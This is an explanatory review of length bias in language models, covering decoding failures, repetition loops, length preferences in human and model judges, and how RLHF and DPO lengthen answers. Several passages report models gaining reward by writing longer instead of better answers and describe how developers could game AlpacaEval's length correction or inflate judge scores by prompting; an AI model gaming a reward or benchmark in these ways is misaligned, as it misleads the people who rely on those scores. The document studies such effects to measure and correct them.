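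A common training setting in translation can add to the bias. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct next token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, worked out what this does to a model that learns its targets perfectly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

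- The end token always has a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, or about 0.000003, even at the first step. The empty translation therefore has at least this probability.
- No token has a probability much above 0.9, so a translation of T tokens has at most about 0.9ᵀ.

The second quantity drops below the first at 121 tokens, so any longer translation must score below the empty one, regardless of the source sentence. Shorter translations also lose probability, since 50 factors of 0.9 reduce it about 200-fold.

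Label smoothing explains only part of the drop in BLEU with a wider beam. When Liang and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 200 on English–German translation, BLEU fell from 40.0 to 37.2 with smoothing and from 40.3 to 38.2 without it. Subtracting the 0.1/32,000 that smoothing adds to every probability, and rescaling, before the search raised the smoothed model's BLEU at beam 200 to 38.0.

### A fault in the most probable output only

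Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, asked whether the models' other outputs were also too short. They trained translation models on transcribed talks and cut the source sentences to a set percentage of their length, from 100% to 0%. The task is ordinary translation when the model gets the full sentence, but as more of the sentence is removed, more outputs become acceptable, as in story writing.

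Riley and Chiang drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence, and the samples had about the right length at every setting. Wide beams produced output that was too short, and the problem grew as the source got shorter. Greedy decoding produced output that was too long and repetitive. Riley and Chiang point out that a model that ignores context would do the same. If the end token is always less probable than "the", greedy decoding writes "the" forever, even though the most probable output is empty, as in the example with 0.02 and 0.5.

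Riley and Chiang also found that label smoothing had almost no effect on the length of beam search output, which conflicts with Liang and colleagues' result. The conflict is unresolved, though Riley and Chiang worked with fairly short sentences from talks, where a penalty on every token adds up to less.

Even a perfect model can have a bad text as its most probable output. Yoshida and colleagues consider a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a training set in which a small share of the abstracts has been replaced by one of ten bad texts, such as an empty one. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable output if the share exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model of that data would have a bad text as its most probable output, but sampling from it would give a bad text only once in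 a trillion tries. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the data would have to be bad before a bad text became the most probable output.

Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. With LLaMA, a base model from Meta, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. Fine-tuning LLaMA on instructions with full answers reduced this to 16% in Alpaca and 7.7% in Guanaco. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer, as the argument predicts.

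They also searched for the most probable output of a given length, though the search was too slow beyond 12 tokens. In a Chinese–English model, the most probable translation of a headline about a bombing in Thailand was empty. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," was only about five times less probable. The most probable outputs of a given length were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a full sentence, so the model had learned what good translations look like even when it gave the empty output the highest probability.

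These are old models, and chat systems normally sample, so users rarely see short-output bias of this kind.

### Controlling length during decoding

Developers can correct for length bias without retraining the model, for example by changing how a search scores complete outputs. Length normalisation divides the logarithm of an output's probability by its number of tokens, and a length reward adds a fixed amount to the score for each token.

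In the example with 0.02 and 0.5, these corrections can switch the highest-scoring output from empty to endless. With normalisation, the empty output scores log 0.02, or −3.9, while longer outputs made of the best token score higher and higher, approaching log 0.5, or −0.69. A length reward also makes longer outputs always score higher once it exceeds 0.69 per token, but below that the empty output still scores highest. Real stop probabilities vary with the text, which makes the corrections less extreme, but developers still have to tune them, often separately for each beam width.

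Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation with exact search on the shorter sentences for which the search was fast enough. It corrected the length of the translations and raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, but plain beam search with a width of 10 still scored slightly higher, at 37.0. Sountsov and Sarawagi found that normalisation helped long replies but made short ones less accurate.

A minimum length blocks the end token until the output has reached a certain number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This ruled out empty translations, but many of the results were only just above the minimum and still too short. Software can also force the end token at a chosen step, but this may cut the text off before it is complete. When Yoshida and colleagues used both a minimum length and a forced end in beam search, the output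 often broke off in mid-sentence. Sentences were complete more often when a small classifier predicted the remaining length and steered the search towards texts that could finish in time.

The third option is to add a fixed amount to the end token's score, which works with sampling as well as search. In the example, adding 1 raises the stop probability from 0.02 to about 0.05 and cuts the average sampled length from 50 tokens to 19. Under greedy decoding, the output doesn't change until the added amount passes 3.2, when the end token scores higher than the best content token and every output is empty.

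### Repetition loops

Most endless output from real models is repetitive. Each time a model repeats a sentence, another copy becomes more probable. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some of their parameters removed, shows that the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly level off near their maximum. This keeps the end token's probability low, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.99, the end token and all the other tokens together have only 0.01.

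Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when a model can escape a repetition loop. Under plain sampling, it always has a chance. If a repeated sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the chance of another full copy is about 90%, and the loop lasts for nine or ten more copies on average. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a token that reaches the threshold by itself is the only candidate. If this is true of every token in the repeated sentence, the loop can never end, which Chen and Wang call a lock. A low temperature makes a lock easier to reach. In software that applies the temperature first, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability at which a token is certain to be the only candidate from 0.9 to about 0.82.

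They tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by feeding them up to 200 copies of a sentence or a piece of structured text. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the loops were locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the test, compared with none under plain sampling.

Loops are still common in current open models, especially reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested such models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose answers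 it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning, because a student model that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and goes back over earlier work 30% of the time. If the student has not learned to distinguish the useful step from four others, it spreads the 70% over all five, at 14% each. Going back, at 30%, is now the most probable single step, so greedy decoding always picks it. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the smaller models still wrote longer responses than their teacher because they still had not learned which step to take.

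*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial models on 700 problems written to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of them. Among commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% with extended reasoning and 6.7% without it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% with it and 7.4% without. Neither looped on AIME problems or on SuperGPQA, a broad test of academic knowledge, so looping in the best commercial models of that year was mostly confined to unusual tasks.

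How often a model loops also depends on the format of the answer. At default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's responses to prompts for ordinary prose and in 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. When the prompts asked for structured output, such as lists of records, the rates were 21% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The usual defence is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. A fixed penalty fails once the loop token is probable enough. Subtracting 3 from the token's score raises the probability at which it locks from 0.9 to 0.9945, but after 200 copies the typical loop token was above 0.998 in ten of the eleven models. Stronger penalties damage normal text, which also has to reuse tokens. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a repetition penalty of 1.30 broke the syntax of a small model's attempts at a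 Rust program and caused 22 of 30 attempts to run to the token limit.

A more selective method called DRY, described in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), penalises a token only if it would extend a passage that has already appeared, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. To protect formatting, a match cannot continue across a line break, colon or quotation mark. DRY therefore works less well on structured text, where such marks come every few tokens and no match gets long enough for a heavy penalty. Chen and Wang found that 61% of locked loops stayed locked under DRY if their longest stretch without such a mark was six tokens, compared with 0.2% if it was eight.

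They closed the gap by making the penalty grow with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred, whatever marks it contains. Across 1,800 structured responses from five models, 150 loops ran to the token limit with DRY alone, and none did when the count was added. DRY also lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, presumably because correct working often repeats earlier expressions. Using the count instead of DRY's match length avoided this loss, and only one of the 1,800 responses reached the limit, but the models' lists contained fewer new items.

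## Do training examples and preference judgements favour longer answers?

Training examples and preference judgements mostly favour longer answers. Judges give higher ratings to models fine-tuned on long examples, the longer answer in a preference pair is somewhat more likely to be the preferred one, and both people and many model judges vote for longer answers. It is harder to tell how much of this is a mistake, because a longer answer often contains more useful content.

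### Fine-tuning on the longest examples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested a very simple way of choosing fine-tuning data, which was to keep the examples with the longest answers. They started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest. They compared the result with versions of the same model trained on three other sets:

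- all 52,000 Alpaca examples
- the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest
- LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had picked from web forums or written themselves

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest examples beat all three. Against the LIMA model, it won 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of the longest examples 3.5 out of 5, below the cutoff of 4.5 that an earlier project had used when filtering Alpaca by the same kind of score.

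On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions, the model trained on the long examples also wrote answers about three times as long as those of the model trained on all of Alpaca. This fits the earlier account of training, in which models learn lower stop probabilities from longer texts. But the average length of the training data doesn't fully determine output length. LIMA's examples are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, yet the models trained on these two sets wrote answers of similar length on the team's main test questions. This is likely because a model learns how long answers to a particular kind of question tend to be.

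Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the result could have come from the judge's length preference. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks:

- They blocked the end token for the first 150 tokens in the two rival models trained on Alpaca data, which brought all the answers to a similar length. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the model trained on the longest examples.
- With Mistral 7B, another small model, they matched lengths through the prompt, for example by asking a rival for a certain number of paragraphs. In one comparison the answers averaged 184 tokens, against 197 for the rival, and both judges still preferred the shorter ones.
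- They doubled the token limit for their best version of Llama 2 7B. Its answers grew by more than a third on average, but its win rate on AlpacaEval went from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They collected 425 judgements from people, whom they told to ignore length. The model trained on the longest examples won 71.0% of the time against the one trained on all of Alpaca.

The first check is weak because blocking the end token forces a model to add filler once its answer is complete, which probably made the rivals' answers worse as well as longer. The third check affects only answers that had reached the old limit, some of which had probably failed to stop at all. The other two checks are better evidence, although people who try to ignore length may not succeed.

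Two further results suggest that answer length did not fully explain the win rates. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the 1,000 longest examples to improve their style and structure, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. After an early stage of fine-tuning on the rewritten examples, the model's answers kept getting shorter as its win rate rose. Long examples still seem to have been better training data for these small models, but a developer who picks them for that reason gets longer output as a side effect.

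### Choosing examples by their probability

Developers also choose fine-tuning examples by how probable they are under the model they want to train, on the theory that a model learns best from text close to what it would write itself. Ranking examples by total probability favours short ones because every extra token lowers the total, which also causes the short-output bias in exact search. The average probability per token can favour long examples instead, because later tokens are usually easier to predict.

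Suppose the first 1,000 tokens of an answer have an average log probability of −0.5 and all later tokens average −0.3. A 1,000-token answer then has a total log probability of −500 and an average of −0.5, while a 4,000-token answer has a total of −1,400 and an average of −0.35. The shorter answer has the higher total, but ranking by average favours the longer one.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found this pattern in reasoning data. They had four reasoning models write five answers to each of 800 mathematics problems, then measured each token's log probability under the base version of Qwen3-4B. Tokens near the end of an answer had higher log probabilities than those near the start, and longer answers had a higher average log probability per token.

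Yet when they kept the five highest-scoring answers per problem, the selected answers were shorter, averaging about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for the rejected ones. The length of the reasoning steps explains this. The first token of a step is hard to predict, because the reasoning could go in several directions, and a long step has more easy tokens to make up for it. In one example, an eight-token step that began "But again" had an average log probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening had −0.41. One of the four source models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote longer steps than the others, and its answers had higher average log probabilities at every length. The selection therefore heavily favoured that model's answers.

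Average probability thus favours long steps, and it favours long answers only if the candidates are otherwise alike. It was also a poor guide to quality. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's base version on different selections from the same answers and tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

| Answers selected for training | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 59.4% |
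| Shortest | 71.2% |
| Random | 73.2% |
| Longest | 77.8% |
| Highest average, corrected for first tokens | 80.0% |

The longest answers beat the shortest by more than six points, so developers again have a good reason to train on long text. The corrected average did even better, which suggests that the longest answers also contain material that doesn't help.

### Who labels the preference pairs

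Preference pairs can favour length more directly, if the preferred answer tends to be the longer one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the preferred answer was longer in three public datasets.

| Dataset | What decided the preferred answer | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People compared two long answers to a general question | 55.7% |
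| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 59.6% |
| RLCD | The instructions under which a model wrote each answer | 63.1% |

Only the WebGPT figure comes from people comparing two answers directly, and it is the lowest. Upvotes come from whoever happens to read the page. In RLCD, nobody judged the answers. A model wrote one answer under instructions meant to produce a good reply and the other under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the dataset labels the first as preferred. The 63.1% therefore reflects how much a model writes when prompted for a good reply, and is not evidence of people's preferences.

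These imbalances are modest, since the longer answer would be preferred 50% of the time if preference had no connection to length. In the Bradley–Terry model, they correspond to a lead for the longer answer, based on length alone, of 0.23 points on WebGPT and 0.54 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues went on to show that reward models trained on the pairs nevertheless give scores that track length closely.

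### Votes in Chatbot Arena

A much larger source of human judgements is Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added style to the calculation:

P(A wins) = logistic(βₐ − βᵦ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

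The logistic function turns a gap in scores into a probability. Here βₐ and βᵦ are the two models' ratings, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33.

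Length had a weight of 0.249. The other three features, which were counts of lists, headings and bold text, had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally rated, the length weight means that a model with a one-unit lead on the rescaled length measure gets about 56% of the votes.

Correcting for length and formatting moved some models several places. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Correcting for length alone took Grok-2 mini to 15th, most of its fall, but raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, so formatting also mattered, even though its weights were small once length was included.

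These weights do not prove that voters like length for its own sake because, as LMSYS points out, the analysis is observational. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer becomes longer and better, and the benefit may appear in the regression as an effect of length. In *chatbot arena analysis*, a personal blog post by ascl1u, the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when the analysis covered only evenly matched models. This is a small piece of evidence that part of the apparent effect of length comes from stronger models writing more.

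The operators have since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the style features. The site, now called Arena, added two more corrections in May 2026, when it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, one corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking, also based on user votes, that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

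### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a model as the judge. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, on the same 805 instructions. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a developer could easily change this score by changing the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. Its score rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. Claude 2.1, a weaker model that normally scored 15.7%, reached 24.4% when told to be detailed, which was higher than GPT-4 Turbo's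 score when told to be concise.

Their remedy is a regression much like Chatbot Arena's. For tested model m, baseline b and instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers m is:

logistic(θₘ − θᵦ + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψᵦ) × γₓ)

- θₘ − θᵦ is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
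- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψᵦ allows one model to cope better with difficult instructions than the other.

Setting the length term to zero in the equation fitted to the judge's verdicts, then recalculating the average, estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.6 and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.46, which gives that model a raw win rate of 61%. With the term set to zero, the win rate is 50%.

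With length control, the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% and the concise version 41.9%. Models that wrote short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places.

The correction can also be abused in the opposite direction. A developer could cut every poor answer to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps φ small, which reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. They also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, which did not correct for style at the time. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). If the improvement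 is real, it suggests that the model judge favoured longer answers more than the human voters did.

### Information or padding?

Some of the swing from 22.9% to 64.3% may be deserved, because a model told to give more detail may add examples, explanations and exceptions that a reader would want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and the amount of information. Desirability covers things like correctness, consistency and tone, and does not depend on length. The amount of information, which they estimate with an entropy measure, tends to grow with length.

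To test this, they changed one part at a time and had GPT-4 judge the results against its own ordinary answers. An answer repeated three times, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also did much worse. Asking for a thorough answer in the prompt raised the win rate, and asking for a brief one lowered it.

These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but a judge could still favour answers with better padding. An answer that is repeated three times or wanders off the subject is obviously defective, whereas the padding that matters in practice is fluent and relevant.

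Hu and colleagues also used human judges and introduced a different way to control for length. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer from the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4's answers.

| GPT-4's instructions | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled | People, answers of matched length |
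|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

People preferred the detailed answers nearly as often as GPT-4 did, and chose the concise ones even less often than it did. This is evidence against the idea that model judges have a stronger length preference than people. Hu and colleagues also take the gap between the length-controlled scores and the human votes as a sign that length control is unreliable. This criticism is only partly fair, because length control estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, so its scores should differ from votes on answers of unequal length. The human votes on answers of matched length are a better comparison. The length-controlled scores are close to those votes for the concise and detailed answers, but nearly ten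 points too low for the third set.

Matching the lengths removed about half the effect in each row. For instance, the detailed answers' lead over 50% shrank from 11.6 points to 6.0. But this cannot settle the dispute, because matching removes the influence of length whether it comes from information or bias. The matched answers may also be worse than ordinary ones, since GPT-4 wrote them to fit a word count.

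A more direct test is to add fluent text that contains nothing new. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with 50 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded each to about 2.8 times its length, adding elaboration but no new facts, and five models compared the short and long versions. An unbiased judge should call these pairs a tie. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

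| Judge | Score on padded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Llama 3.3-70B chose the padded answer in 22 more pairs than it chose the original, which is hard to explain except as a preference for length. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the original in six more pairs than the padded answer, a difference small enough that it could be chance. One model wrote all the padding, and a judge might reasonably find some of the elaboration helpful even without new facts. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

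Soumik then reversed the test by pairing 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs, so all of them could recognise missing content. Three had also favoured longer text that added no information, so their preference for length is partly a response to content and partly an error.

Formatting may add to the confusion, because longer answers have more room for headings and lists. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with such formatting to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

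There is less evidence on how people judge pure padding. The Arena votes and Hu and colleagues' experiment both show that people choose longer answers, but those answers also differed in content. A judge who prefers more information does not necessarily prefer accurate information. The entropy measure counts false statements the same way as true ones, and a judge who does not check facts may do the same. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters may go by surface features because factual accuracy is hard to assess. Model judges may have a similar weakness, since *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

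## How does preference training make answers longer, and can this be corrected?

Preference training can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a large increase in output length. Developers can undo much of this increase, but some corrections make models less accurate or more overconfident. Developers also cannot determine from preference data alone how long an answer should be.

### How a slight preference grows

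If RLHF did nothing but raise the reward model's scores, the language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible result of this trade-off:

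new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

A smaller β allows a larger change.

Suppose that reward/β rises by c with every extra token, and that the starting model has a constant stop probability h. An answer of n tokens, counting the end token, starts with probability h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, and training multiplies this by exp(cn). Each extra token now multiplies the probability by (1 − h)exp(c), where before it was 1 − h. The lengths keep their geometric distribution, with a new mean of

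1 / (1 − (1 − h)exp(c))

With h = 0.01 and c = 0.005, the chance of continuing at each step rises from 0.99 to about 0.995. This roughly halves the chance of stopping, so the mean length rises from 100 tokens to about 198.

The judges' preference behind this change can be tiny. If β is 0.1, a common setting, c = 0.005 means that the reward rises by 0.05 points per 100 tokens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would then choose an answer 51.2% of the time over an equally good one that is 100 tokens shorter. If they chose the longer answer 52.5% of the time, the mean length would be about 20,000 tokens. At a slightly higher percentage, longer texts would always be more probable than shorter ones, and only the token limit would end the output.

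This example illustrates the mechanism but exaggerates the size of the effect. Real answers to a given prompt vary less in length than a constant stop probability implies, so favoring the longer ones raises the average less. If the lengths followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 20, the same c of 0.005 would add only 2 tokens. Real training also stops short of the optimum, and real rewards don't rise steadily with length.

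### Reward gains that came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much preference training lengthens the answers of models with 7 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise a fine-tuned model's scores. Its answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

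"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing scores within each band before and after training. If answers of similar length score no higher after training, the model has gained reward only by writing longer ones. Improvement within bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The figure for Stack may be high partly because its answers were already close to the length limit and could not grow much longer.

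They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives win rates against the original fine-tuned model, with the average length in tokens in brackets. OpenAI models that simulate human annotators judged the comparisons.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
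|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers from the original model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The judges' preference for length cannot fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the length-only reward did, but a lower win rate. Training towards a length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

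The rewards learned from thousands of preference judgements did no better than a formula with no access to the content, at least according to these judges. On WebGPT, the learned reward gained two percentage points over the formula but made answers almost twice as long.

### Why reward models learn length

Longer answers were preferred only slightly more often in the WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair throughout training.

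For most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero, meaning the reward model never learned to tell them apart. It learned to score the preferred answer much higher in only a small set of "easy" pairs, and in most of those the preferred answer was longer. When it scored a rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. Length was easier for the model to learn than most of the qualities that made one answer better than another.

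An obvious remedy is to balance the data. The team removed pairs until every difference in length was about equally common in both directions, with mixed results:

- On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than a coin toss.
- On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. The language model trained with this reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the 203 it had started with, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO model.
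- On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the lengths were balanced.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from training on fewer pairs. But the Stack result shows that a reward model can learn features other than length when the data contains them, and that preference training does not have to make answers longer.

Changes to the reinforcement learning step helped less consistently. On WebGPT, ignoring very long answers during training kept the average at 127 tokens, and rescaling the rewards kept it at 128. Both versions did nearly as well as the model that averaged 230 tokens, winning 48% and 49% of comparisons with it. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average to 120 tokens but lowered the win rate to 45%. With a direct length penalty, training did not raise the reward on WebGPT and Stack.

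### How length enters direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model that could learn to favour length, but it lengthens answers too. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ is the logistic function. The term β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] acts as a reward, and training widens the gap between the preferred answer's reward and the rejected one's.

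The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so this reward is also a sum over tokens. If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 300-token answer gains 3. When the preferred answer is longer, small increases spread over its many tokens easily reduce the loss.

The effect on the end token is simple to work out for a model with a constant stop probability h. The derivative of an answer's log probability with respect to the end token's score is 1 − nh, where n is the number of tokens. DPO raises one answer and lowers the other, so the two 1s cancel and leave

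−h × (n₊ − n₋)

If the stop probability h is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the push on the end token's score is −0.5. If both answers are equally long, it is zero. Training on a dataset in which preferred answers are longer on average therefore lowers the stop probability from the start, even if no annotator considered where an answer should end. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that DPO encourages verbosity when preferred answers are systematically longer.

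Park and colleagues measured the result on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In their Anthropic dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In their dataset of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of either set of answers. A smaller β made them longer still, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

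### Corrections to the DPO loss

Park and colleagues' remedy, known as R-DPO, subtracts α points from the reward for each token. When they carried this through the derivation of DPO, it added one term to the loss:

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] + α(n₊ − n₋) )

The extra term makes the loss smaller from the start for pairs whose preferred answer is longer, so they have less influence on the model, and it gives more influence to pairs whose preferred answer is shorter.

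With R-DPO's length penalty, answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's. At the same β, R-DPO's win rate did not differ significantly from ordinary DPO's, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. Ordinary DPO can also produce shorter answers if β is large, but a large β limits every kind of improvement. Compared with DPO models whose answers were equally short because of a large β, R-DPO had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

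*SimPO* (2024), by Meng, Xia and Chen, changes the reward itself. It drops the starting model and uses the average log probability per token:

reward = (β/n) × log π(y)

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the rest of the method. The loss has the same logistic form as DPO's but adds a margin γ. The model gives the correct preference a probability above 50% only if the preferred answer's reward exceeds the rejected one's by more than γ.

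Averaging greatly weakens the link to length before scaling by β, but it does not guarantee that the model will keep its original answer length. In the example with a constant stop probability, the push on the end token becomes 1/n₊ − 1/n₋. For answers of 150 and 100 tokens, this is about −0.003, compared with −0.5 for DPO. Multiplying by β, which can be as high as 10 in SimPO and is often 0.1 in DPO, gives pushes of about −0.03 and −0.05.

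*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps the DPO loss but computes an answer's probability differently, so that extra length counts for less. It reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter. However, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried a length penalty and R-DPO in repeated rounds of preference training, and both shortened the answers only a little.

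### The stop probability after DPO

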